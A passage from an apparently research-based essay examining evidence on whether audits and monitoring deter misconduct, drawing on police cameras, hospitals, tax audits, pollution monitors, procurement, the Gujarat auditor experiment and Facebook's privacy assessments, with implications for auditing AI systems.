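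Most of this advice would suit a teacher better than an inspector. Feedback is usually thought to work because professionals want to treat patients well and change their habits when data show they are falling short. Learning of this kind can correct mistakes that a threat can't. This explanation also fits the failure at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where judges would rarely learn that they had a bad habit from an occasional memo about one case. Curda found that the Board had not fully analysed the causes of its most common errors.

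Some of the improvement among doctors could still come from expecting the audit. Doctors who know that someone is counting their prescriptions may take more care before they see any figures, and a comparison with top performers appeals to their pride as well as their curiosity. If a trial compares doctors who get audit and feedback with doctors who get neither, it measures the combined effect of these influences. To separate them, researchers would have to announce the audit well before the first feedback and measure the doctors' work in between, as the late reports in Telangana happened to allow.

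### Police cameras

Supporters of body-worn cameras for police hoped for a deterrent effect, with officers following the rules and using less force because they knew they were being recorded. A 2012 experiment in Rialto, California, suggested that cameras did have a calming effect. It was for years the most commonly cited study on the subject, according to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*.

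A much larger trial in Washington, DC, found no such effect. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock report in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* that the city's police randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers in 2015 and 2016, while another 1,035 went without. The rules required officers with cameras to start recording as soon as a call came in. They seem to have obeyed, since they uploaded an average of 665 videos a year, compared with 14 for the other officers.

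Over at least seven months, officers with cameras reported slightly more uses of force than officers without them, about 74 more per 1,000 officers a year. They also received slightly more complaints, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers found no effect on arrests or court outcomes, and the results were similar in all seven police districts.

The researchers considered whether the trial had missed a real effect. About a third of calls involved officers from both groups, so a camera on one officer might have restrained a colleague without one. But then use of force and complaints should have fallen across the whole department when the cameras arrived, and they did not. Bystanders' phones and street cameras might already have been deterring misconduct, but body cameras made no difference at night either, when fewer other cameras are filming.

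A harder problem is that the figures on force came from the officers' own reports. If the cameras led officers to report incidents they would previously have left out, the figures could have hidden a real fall in force. Yokum and colleagues find it implausible that this hid a large effect. The complaints give this view some support, since they came from the public and did not fall.

Other randomised trials have produced mixed results. In a series of experiments in Britain and the United States, police use of force rose at some sites and fell at others, and complaints fell in only some experiments. Many trials were small, and small trials will produce scattered results even if cameras have no effect. Others assigned cameras to shifts instead of officers, so the same officer worked with and without one, and habits formed on camera may have carried over to shifts without it. The Washington trial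 avoided both problems and deserves more weight than any of the others, though it covers only one police department.

One possible reason for its result is that camera footage works as an audit only if somebody watches it and compares it with the rules. The average video lasted just over 11 minutes, which works out to about 120 hours of footage per officer a year, and about 145,000 hours for all 1,189 officers. Supervisors could watch only a small part of that, and officers could easily work this out. Footage helps to establish what happened after a complaint, which raises the detection rate for those incidents, but the audit rate for everything else stays low unless the department also commits to checking videos at random. Nobody in Washington compared cameras alone with cameras plus random checks, so this explanation remains untested.

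### Reading every parole hearing

Software could make it much cheaper to look through such records. *The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) proposes using it on parole hearings in California, where a state board decides which eligible prisoners to release. The board holds about 6,000 hearings a year, each run by a commissioner and a deputy. State law requires them to release a candidate unless that person poses an unreasonable risk to public safety, but they have wide discretion in judging the risk.

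In California, the governor's office reviews every decision to grant parole but only a small fraction of the refusals, and a court will overturn a refusal only if there is almost no evidence for it. Commissioners can therefore expect a mistaken release to be reviewed, but not a mistaken refusal. A prisoner who is refused parole must wait between three and fifteen years for the next hearing. Researchers have found the decisions difficult to check because most hearing transcripts run to 100 to 150 pages. Earlier studies relied on people to read the transcripts and covered about 750 hearings at most.

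The Recon Approach has two parts. In the first, called "reconnaissance", language software reads every transcript and extracts about 50 facts, such as the crime, the time served and the date of the prisoner's last disciplinary offence. Statistical models then estimate how much each fact influences the outcome, and can compare Black and non-Black candidates with otherwise similar records.

The second part, "reconsideration", looks for individual decisions that don't fit the pattern. Suppose commissioners release 90% of candidates who have served over 25 years, completed more than 15 rehabilitation programmes and kept a clean record for five years. The software would flag the other 10%, and a person would decide whether each refusal was justified. A refusal becomes final only after 120 days, so the board would have time to change it.

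Bell and colleagues insist on using both parts together. If commissioners were generally harsher on Black candidates, a harsh decision about a Black candidate would fit the pattern, and the software might not flag it. Reconnaissance is meant to reveal the bias in that pattern. Even then, the software detects inconsistency rather than error, so it can miss a mistake that every commissioner makes and flag a decision that is unusual for a good reason.

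In *Project recon*, Hong (2023) carried out the first part on 35,105 hearings from 2007 to 2019, about five million pages of text. After allowing for the facts of the case, Hong found that a candidate's chances depended significantly on which commissioner ran the hearing. Race affected the quality of candidates' legal representation and their voice in the hearing, and both predicted the outcome. The analysis can't allow for anything the transcripts leave out, such as a candidate's manner, but it covers far more hearings than anyone had read before.

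Cheap review of this kind would most strengthen the first premise of the deterrence argument, that auditees expect an audit, because it could raise the audit rate for refusals from a small fraction to nearly 100%. It would also strengthen the second premise, that an audit would find a breach, at least for biases that are visible only across thousands of hearings. These gains depend on access to the records, and the researchers had to sue to get some of theirs. Stanford HAI's *A New Direction for Machine Learning in Criminal Law* (2021) therefore recommends stronger public-records laws.

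The software would not strengthen the third premise, that a finding would have bad consequences for the auditee. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that one parole board might use the results to reverse thousands of refusals, while another might reverse only a handful and still boast about its advanced technology. A commissioner who expected the board to act like the second would have little to fear from the software, just as the nurses in Udaipur eventually had little to fear from the clock.

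The software might help a little with the fourth premise, that auditees can change what they do. Commissioners may not know they are harsher than their colleagues, and some might correct themselves once they found out, as the NBA's referees apparently did, though that would be learning rather than deterrence.

Neither work measures an effect on commissioners. Bell and colleagues call the effect on the quality of decisions an open question. The hearings Hong analysed took place before the researchers had published the idea, so they can't show how commissioners behave when they know that software will compare their decisions. If commissioners did respond, they might not become fairer, because the safest way to avoid a flag is to decide as most colleagues would, even when a commissioner has good reason to think they would be wrong.

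## Does better conduct last after the audit and extend to what is not checked?

An audit takes up a small part of an auditee's year and usually covers a small part of its work. In Brazil the effect on corruption showed no sign of fading, but in Puerto Rico the improvement had disappeared by the next round of audits. In Java, officials seem to have stolen less money but partly made up for it by giving jobs to their relatives. Fading and displacement are easier to see in hospitals, tax records, air pollution and public purchasing, where researchers have had continuous records.

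### While the inspectors are in the building

The Joint Commission, a private body, accredits most American hospitals. Its inspectors arrive unannounced, usually every 18 to 36 months, and spend several days watching staff at work. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) used insurance records to compare older patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it. Hospitals could not choose the week, and the two groups were similar.

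Of the patients from visit weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.21% of the others. Adjusting for the remaining differences between patients left a gap of 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The confidence interval only just excludes zero. The gap was wider in major teaching hospitals, at 5.93% against 6.41%. It is unclear what staff did differently, because the researchers found no significant change in the infections and other complications they measured.

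A hospital that expects an unannounced inspection every two years has about a 1% chance of one in any given week, and everyone knows when it has begun. Random timing stops the hospital from preparing in advance, but it evidently does not achieve its other aim of keeping staff at their best all year. This is an argument for more frequent checks or for measures that work without an inspector present.

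We cannot tell from the comparison whether the prospect of a visit raises standards every week, because the hospitals faced that prospect throughout. Studies of accreditation as a whole do not help much. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review, found 15 studies in which accreditation went with better results for patients and 5 in which it did not. Several of these studies compared hospitals that met the standards well with hospitals that met them badly, and the former may have had better results for other reasons. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* followed hospitals over time and found no significant gain.

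Observers have a much larger effect on hand cleaning. Srigley and colleagues (2014) compared hand cleaning in front of a human auditor with the record of an electronic system. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports that they found about three times as much when the auditor was there. (The "Hawthorne effect" is the change in people's behaviour when they know somebody is observing them.) Another team counted 21 hand cleanings an hour with an observer and 8 without.

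In an intensive care unit in São Paulo, human observers recorded hand hygiene compliance of 56.3% in one phase of a study and 64.7% in the next. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that when no observer was present, an electronic system recorded 40.3%, over more than 26,000 occasions. Night shifts could explain part of this gap, since the system ran around the clock. Even so, a hospital that relied on the observers would have greatly overestimated its compliance.

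*Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* explains that the observer effect depends partly on how low compliance is initially and how easily people can improve it. Using a gel dispenser takes seconds, so a nurse can start when the auditor walks in and stop when the auditor leaves. A Javanese village could not thicken its road just for the auditor's visit. Where people can change their conduct immediately, random visits do little good if the auditor is easy to spot.

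### Monitoring that never stops

An electronic system that runs all the time leaves no hours unobserved. Staats, Dai and colleagues (*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, 2017) followed more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years while such a system tracked each person's hand hygiene.

Hand-washing compliance rose and then slowly declined. After three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, according to KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand washing puzzle* (2018). The researchers calculated that the whole gain would take ten years to disappear, so the system still did a lot of good.

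A low audit rate can't explain the decline, because the system monitored staff continuously. Staff may have noticed, as the nurses in Udaipur did, that little happened to people with poor figures. The researchers warn that managers cannot simply "monitor and forget". Managers can't increase the frequency of monitoring that is already continuous, but they can change whether anyone acts on the results.

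Staats and colleagues report that some hospital units later stopped tracking individuals but kept monitoring the dispensers. Compliance in those units fell below its level before monitoring began. This would be expected if monitoring had weakened people's own reasons for washing their hands, as a fine seems to have weakened parents' reasons for collecting their children on time at the Israeli day-care centres. But the study did not choose these units at random. If hospitals dropped the tracking where it was already going badly, some of the decline would have happened anyway. Still, the result suggests that a temporary programme could leave conduct worse than before.

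### Why a tax audit lasts longer

British taxpayers who file their own returns respond to audits for much longer. The tax authority audits some returns at random, and *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) uses more than 53,000 of these audits to track what people declared afterwards. About one in three filers had been declaring too little.

Audited taxpayers reported more tax for five years after the audit. This change in reporting produced between 60% and 65% of the revenue from an audit, or roughly £150 to £185 for every £100 that the auditors recovered directly.

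The effect lasted longer for stable sources of income than for unstable ones. The researchers attribute this to the information an audit gives the tax authority, which limits later cheating. If auditors find that a landlord earns £10,000 a year in rent, the landlord cannot easily declare £6,000 the next year. A trader whose profits vary can more easily declare a lower figure, because the profits might really have fallen. Fear of another audit explains this difference less well, since it should apply to every kind of income.

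Only people whose returns contained errors changed what they declared after an audit. Honest taxpayers did not start to cheat, as they might have once they had seen what an audit was like. Around two-thirds of the random audits therefore had no lasting effect on the person audited, and any wider benefit had to come from other taxpayers hearing about them.

*Firms Response to Tax Enforcement through Audits*, a study of companies in Chile, found that the effects of tax audits lasted up to a year, rather than five, and were concentrated among the smallest firms. The Chilean tax authority did not choose those firms at random, so the comparison is less reliable. If small firms' income is also less stable, a shorter effect would fit the British explanation.

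These findings support repeat audits at an interval that depends on how quickly the auditor's information goes out of date. Random timing matters less for tax audits than for hand-washing checks in hospitals, because a tax audit gives officials a figure to compare with every later return. Observing hand-washing provides no information that would expose a lapse the following week.

### One day in six

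The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a limit on fine particles in outdoor air and judges each county by the readings of fixed monitors. If a county exceeds the limit, its factories face stricter permits and more inspections, and it can lose federal money for highways. Many monitors collect the particles on a filter that a technician has to handle, so to save money the EPA lets some of them run only one day in six, on dates it used to publish a year ahead.

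Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a satellite to measure the haze above 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. The air was 1.6% dirtier on days when the monitors were off than on days when they were on, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause of the gap, and two further tests support this. There was no gap around more than 800 other monitoring sites, which mostly follow the same schedule but measure pollutants that have no such legal limit. When 490 of the one-in-six-day sites closed, the gap there disappeared.

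The gap was above 7% when the previous month's readings had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Factories rarely see last month's readings, but local governments do, and Zou suspects that these governments helped to coordinate the response. They were also 10% more likely to issue public warnings on days when the monitors were running, asking people to drive less and save energy. This increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it can explain at most part of the gap.

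After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting emissions briefly and then returning to normal, rather than moving them to unmonitored days. Monitoring made the air a little cleaner one day in six, but regulators took that day as representative of the other five.

Near monitors that ran every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Zou concludes that doubling the frequency, from every sixth day to every third, may be enough to remove much of the problem. By the EPA's 1993 figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 on a daily one. Daily monitoring at all of the roughly 600 six-day sites would therefore have cost about $12 million more a year.

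Newer data make that conclusion less certain. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports a similar analysis for 2014 to 2020.

| Monitor's schedule | Extra pollution on days off, Zou (2001–2013) | Extra pollution when offline, Inspector General (2014–2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Every sixth day | 1.6% | inconclusive |
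| Every third day | under 0.3%, possibly chance | about 9% |
| Every day | none | about 4% |

The last row compares two different things. Zou tested whether air quality near daily monitors followed the six-day calendar and found that it did not. The Inspector General tested whether the air was worse on days when a daily monitor was offline, for example for maintenance. A local agency could schedule maintenance for a day it expects to be smoggy, although the inspectors found no case of this. The inspectors also estimated pollution with a model that relies partly on the monitors' own readings, and the model might work differently on days when a reading is missing.

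The 9% figure for every third day contradicts Zou more directly. When the inspectors compared air quality site by site, 36% of the sites on intermittent schedules had worse air while their monitors were offline, but some others had better air. The EPA's air office replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but did not share them.

Both studies support less predictable timing. By December 2024, the EPA had acted on the recommendation to stop posting the calendar. State and local agencies still receive the calendar because they run the monitors, and Zou suspects local governments of coordinating the response to it. Hiding a fixed schedule from factories is a weaker remedy than drawing the dates at random or monitoring every day.

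The EPA also audits the local agencies but checks very little of what they report. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, it examined about 20 data points in detail. The EPA's Office of Inspector General estimates that such an agency submits 446,004 data points on fine particles alone over the three years an audit covers. Comparing every site with satellite data would find suspicious patterns with far less work than reading more entries by hand, and the EPA has agreed to build a screening tool.

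### When the better procedure is the riskier one

Public bodies in Chile can buy goods by holding an open auction or by contracting directly with a supplier they choose. Direct contracts are legal on any of 21 grounds, such as an emergency or the lack of a second supplier. The government considers auctions more competitive and had been urging officials to use them. Its auditors assumed that audits would, if anything, encourage the use of auctions.

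*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found the opposite. In 2011 and 2012, the national comptroller scored public bodies by importance and grouped them using secret cutoffs. Bodies just above a cutoff were very similar to those just below it, but were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. The share of their spending that went through auctions was 7 to 9 points lower, and direct contracts made up most of the difference. More than half of the extra direct contracts cited an emergency, the ground most prone to overuse.

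To find out why, the researchers had the comptroller carry out special audits of 105 purchases and record every check.

| | Direct contract | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per purchase | 19 | 51 |
| Breaches found per purchase | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Breaches found per check | 9% | 9% |
| Purchases with a breach serious enough for a formal investigation | 12% | 24% |

An official who chose an auction, the procedure the government preferred, could expect more than twice as many findings as one who chose a direct contract. Auctions have more steps, and the auditors' checklist covered them. Officials were no more careless in auctions, as the third row shows. In a survey of 213 purchasing officers, 73% rated the consequences of audit findings as at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary. Few expected dismissal or prosecution, but many expected reprimands and damage to their careers.

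Because of the shift, fewer purchases had more than three bidders, and suppliers that already worked with the public body won more of its contracts. Prices also rose by about 10% to 15% among products whose purchasing had shifted most and whose prices the researchers could compare, but these products were a small and untypical part of all purchases.

Only about 4% of the officials surveyed thought another audit was unlikely. Neither random timing nor more frequent audits would have solved the problem, and more audits with the same checklist might have made it worse. The auditors needed to look harder at the choice of procedure, starting with whether the emergency was real, and could have limited their checks of each auction to a sample of the steps. The comptroller has since made audits more likely for direct contracts. Even before that reform, the distortion had roughly halved by the second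 year, perhaps because unaudited bodies had heard about the checklist too.

### Did Brazil's audits cut health care along with corruption?

Officials who fear breaking a purchasing rule can also buy less. In an early paper on the Brazilian audits, Guilherme Lichand, Marcos Lopes and Marcelo Medeiros found less corruption in health programmes, but spending had fallen so far that corruption per dollar spent went up (presented in DemocracySpot's *Could Corruption Be Good For Your Health?*, 2016).

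In *The Dark Side of the Contract*, Lichand and Fernandes (2019) studied contracts from the state of São Paulo between 2011 and 2015. They separated cases in which only the municipality had been audited from cases in which only the supplier had, through its work elsewhere. When only the municipality had been audited, spending was up to 29% lower and over-invoicing at least 29% less likely than in contracts where neither had been audited. When only the supplier had been audited, spending was up to 23% higher and over-invoicing at least 47% more likely. Suppliers had apparently moved their business, and some of the corruption, to other towns.

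Suppliers' moves matter for every study that compares audited towns with unaudited ones. When the researchers ignored these moves, past audits seemed to cut the probability of over-invoicing by about 6%. When they accounted for them, the estimate was a 0.65% increase, which is practically no change. This result is not enough to overturn Avis and colleagues' finding that audits reduced corruption across Brazil, because the lottery that selected towns for audit did not determine where suppliers went next, and an invoice above the budgeted amount can have an honest explanation.

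Health care seems to have suffered as well. After an audit within 75 kilometres, spending fell by up to 35% more in health programmes that involve a lot of purchasing than in those that involve little. Vaccination coverage and the number of hospital beds fell, and preventable deaths rose. Some officials may have lost interest in purchases they could no longer profit from, while others probably feared that an innocent mistake would look like corruption. In a training programme that the government assigned at random, trained officials made fewer invoicing mistakes without cutting their spending, which supports the second explanation at least in part.

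*Effects of Anti-Corruption Audits on Early-Life Mortality* (Ramos, Nichter and colleagues, 2022) found a much more favorable result from the same audits. Using records of individual deaths from 2001 to 2015, it estimates that an audited municipality had 0.48 fewer deaths of children under five each year, a fall of about 6%. About 0.30 of those 0.48 deaths were from preventable causes, and the estimated change in other deaths was not statistically significant. The overall effect was not significant in the first year, but it grew to 0.56 fewer deaths in the fifth year and 0.84 in the tenth.

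The results may differ partly because the studies cover different periods. Lichand and Fernandes looked at the year or two after a nearby audit, when frightened officials might well have stopped buying, and Ramos and colleagues looked at the following decade. Both results could also arise if audits drove suppliers and corruption into unaudited towns. Health there would then have got worse, and the audited towns would look better by comparison even if nothing in them had improved. In that case, some of the 7,014 deaths that Ramos and colleagues estimate the audits prevented might have happened elsewhere. Nobody has yet analysed the suppliers' movements and the death records together.

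Either way, the auditors would learn more by widening the audit to cover suppliers, neighbouring towns and whether the clinic had vaccines than by checking purchasing paperwork more often.

### The next version, and use outside the test

The end of an audit does not change how a fixed version of a piece of software behaves. If a hiring tool treats a set of test applicants fairly in January, the same version should treat them much the same way in June. But an update can change how the tool behaves. New York's hiring law requires a bias audit every year, and if the maker updated its tool every month, a yearly audit would examine one version in twelve. The others might be better or worse, even if nobody meant to cheat.

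Software can also do well in a test and badly in ordinary use. The innocent explanation is that developers fix what auditors measure. This may be why face-analysis products became nearly perfect at labelling gender but remained poor at estimating age. Zou mentions a less innocent case, Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emissions limits in official tests but not on the road.

Repeating the test deals with the first problem, that conduct may get worse after the audit. This is cheaper for software than for hospitals, because an auditor who has kept the old test and its results can run it on each new version and see at once whether anything has got worse, much as a tax officer compares this year's return with the audited one. Repeating the test, however often, does not help with the second problem, that conduct may improve only where it is checked. For that, the auditor needs records of how the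 product treated its real users, from dates the developer did not choose.

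## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Most of the auditors in the previous sections worked for a government, so an institution unhappy with its auditor could not hire another. Auditors of AI systems more often work for the company they examine, as ORCAA did at HireVue, and under the Digital Services Act platforms also choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who depends on the auditee for next year's fee has a reason to overlook a breach, which weakens deterrence. An experiment with factories in western India measured how serious this problem can be and what happens when a regulator tries to fix it.

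### Buying a pollution report in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, the factory hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons. They measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. A firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A factory that sent no report could lose its water and electricity.

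Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and factories all agreed the audit system produced unreliable information. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the results.

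The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put about half of them into the new system for 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks, and ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

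Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported dust levels in chimney smoke between 75% and 100% of the legal limit at 73% of factories, and above the limit at 7%. In the re-checks, 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit. The auditors had apparently been choosing figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

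The table covers all the pollutants and treats the re-checks as the truth. The last row is the second row divided by the first.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to re-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of breaches that auditors reported | about 35% | about 86% |

Factories in both groups faced the same three visits a year, and about equal shares of them submitted reports. The new system therefore didn't change the audit rate, but it made an audit more likely to reveal a breach to the regulator. Olken's experiment in Java instead raised the audit rate without changing how well auditors could detect theft. Some false reporting continued under the new system, since auditors still placed 39% of factories just below the dust limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

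### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audit visits, surveyors measured pollution in both groups, including at factories that had never submitted a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower among factories in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%.

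The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose only 2.7 percentage points, from 57%, and that rise could be due to chance. The average depends partly on a few factories in the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had long records of violations.

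Only the worst polluters responded, probably because the regulator rarely punished small breaches severely. Factories with readings less than 1.5 times the limit received a closure notice or lost their electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for those above ten times the limit. Better reporting therefore raised the expected penalty a lot for the dirtiest factories but very little for those slightly over the limit.

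Duflo and her co-researchers assume that factories cleaned up because they knew the regulator would get more reliable reports. This is plausible, but the survey came after two years of more honest reporting. By then some factories could have been reacting to a penalty, or to the pollution-control advice that auditors also had to provide. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that honest auditors improve conduct than that the prospect of an honest audit is enough to do so.

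### Which of the changes mattered?

The experiment tested the four changes as a package because there were too few factories to try each one separately, but it offers some evidence on two of them. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, although it had been falling until then. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that re-checks work by themselves. After the colleges re-checked one of an auditor's old-system factories, that auditor's readings at other old-system factories became more accurate, even though the factories still chose and paid the auditor.

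The effects of random assignment and central payment cannot be separated from those of the other changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others to work. An auditor on higher pay could still take a bribe. Re-checks would be a weak incentive if auditors could still win customers through a reputation for leniency, and an auditor assigned at random would still cut corners if the fee did not cover the laboratory work.

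In the experiment's second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. The difference therefore cannot be explained merely by the new system attracting more honest people.

J-PAL reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor regulators choose who audits whom. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since written random assignment into national rules. Those rules leave fees to later guidelines, which will strongly affect whether auditors earn enough to take the measurements. The original experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the re-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

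### Facebook's privacy assessments

In November 2011 Facebook agreed to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, that it had deceived users about the privacy of their information. The settlement required the company to set up a privacy programme and obtain outside assessments of it. The first was due within 180 days and another every two years for 20 years (FTC, *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, 2011), so Facebook could be almost certain that it would be examined.

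Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to do the assessment, as the Daily Herald reported, although the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described its programme as nine "assertions" supported by 61 "controls", which included staff training and yearly reviews of privacy risks. Facebook designed these controls, and PwC tested whether they were operating. The assessment excluded companies that Facebook had bought but still ran independently, except where they used Facebook's controls.

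The FTC asked about this gap in June 2015, when it wanted PwC to verify in detail how the assessment had dealt with acquisitions. PwC addressed its reply to Facebook, which it called "our client", on the understanding that Facebook would forward it. When the FTC raised the subject again two years later, PwC wrote little more than that Facebook's own description was consistent with the controls PwC had tested.

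PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" in the two years to February 2017, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy campaign group that obtained a redacted copy of the report. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested data on tens of millions of Facebook users, later estimated at 87 million. EPIC's *FOIA Cases* dates the collection to between 2014 and 2016, within the periods PwC had assessed. Facebook already knew about the improper transfer when PwC wrote its 2017 report, but the redacted version does not make clear whether Facebook had told PwC.

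In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the earlier order by deceiving users about their control over their data. Three rounds of assessments had not prevented the central failure, which journalists exposed.

Google's assessments had a similar record. Less than a year after Google signed its own agreement, the FTC sued it for bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that the FTC acted on a story in the *Wall Street Journal*. PwC, also Google's assessor, had given the company a clean bill of health. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer-protection bureau when it negotiated both agreements, told MLex that "we probably would write them differently" now.

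Unlike the Gujarat experiment, these cases do not isolate the effect of who pays the auditor. An assessor paid by the FTC, with the same instructions to test Facebook's own controls, might also have found that they worked. The assessments may also have prevented other failures, which we cannot rule out without a comparable company that was not assessed. But a company in Facebook's position had little reason to fear an assessor who checked its internal routines and answered the regulator's questions through the company's lawyers.

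Since the 2019 settlement, assessors have had to rely on their own fact-gathering and sampling, and Mark Zuckerberg has had to certify personally that Facebook is complying (FTC, 2019). The first assessment under the new terms found gaps and weaknesses, MLex reported. The order required the assessor to identify any gaps, according to Facebook's own account, *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021). The more critical report may therefore reflect better instructions, although an assessor starting work soon after a $5 billion penalty would probably have been stricter anyway.

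### Lessons from cars, factories and restaurants

Gujarat's old arrangement was fairly common. Raji and colleagues compare ten American third-party audit schemes, in areas from organic food to nursing homes. In all six schemes that use private auditors, the auditee selects and pays them. In the other four, the regulator chooses the auditors, who are public officials.

Their review of other industries finds plenty of evidence that customers look for leniency. Car owners are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their vehicle, and stations with more chances to sell them other services are more likely to pass cars that exceed the limit. Financial auditors also do worse work when they hope to sell the client other services. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001, and also earned consulting fees from it.

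Auditors can also become too familiar with a client. In a study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories, auditors were more lenient at factories they had inspected before. The evidence for rotating auditors, the obvious remedy, is mixed because a new auditor may need months to understand a complicated business. Duflo and her co-researchers therefore suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client takes a lot of work. This would be the case at a large AI company.

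Raji and her co-authors cite the Gujarat experiment as showing that auditors are more accurate when a common fund pays them. But the experiment tested four changes together, so the improvement can't be credited to the common fund alone. Their proposal for AI is closer to the full set of changes. They want a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay, and an oversight board to monitor the auditors' work.

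Some consider lack of access the most serious weakness of AI auditing. Even an independent auditor can't find much if the company decides what to show. One analysis of PwC's inspections of factory working conditions found that they had missed major violations, partly because managers screened the information inspectors received and the workers they interviewed. ORCAA's audit of HireVue examined documentation for a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the data or models. Companies often object that wider access would expose trade secrets, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face-recognition software through an interface that keeps the underlying model hidden.

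Auditors also need to agree on what they are looking for. In one study, food-safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent. AI auditors are further from agreement. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to algorithm audits, and surveyed 152 of them. They found that the field lacked widely used standards and that it was hard to verify a company's claim that its product had passed an audit.

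The evidence on publishing results is less consistent. Some studies found that food businesses complied better once their inspection results were public, while others found no effect, and some restaurant-grading schemes had grade inflation. Raji and her co-authors favour a register of audit reports, with summaries available to the public or to approved applicants. They also point to a compromise in American accounting, where the body that oversees audit firms keeps certain defects in a firm's work confidential if the firm fixes them within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to fix the defects, but investors aren't told about the ones it has corrected.

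### Checking the paperwork

The accounting scholar Michael Power made a broader criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997), after auditing had spread through British public services. He argued that auditors of large organisations can't examine most of the work, so they examine the systems that are supposed to control it. Organisations respond by making those systems easy to audit. The audit can then become a ritual that reassures outsiders without giving them much information about the quality of the work. When something goes wrong, people usually demand more auditing.

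Facebook's 61 controls fit this description well. So do the audits in Java, where many findings concerned ledgers and receipts, and those in Chile, where a long checklist discouraged officials from using auctions. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expect something similar under the new European and British laws on online platforms. They warn that established audit firms could impose their standardised methods on the field and crowd out more ambitious ways of studying algorithms.

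Checking controls can be useful, because nobody could inspect every decision at a company with thousands of engineers. A rule that a model must pass certain tests before release, for example, is worth checking. But the auditor also needs to compare the control with what happens to users. Changing auditors' incentives can also keep audits from becoming a ritual. Auditors in Gujarat had filled in forms with invented numbers for years, but many began to report real pollution once their incentives changed.

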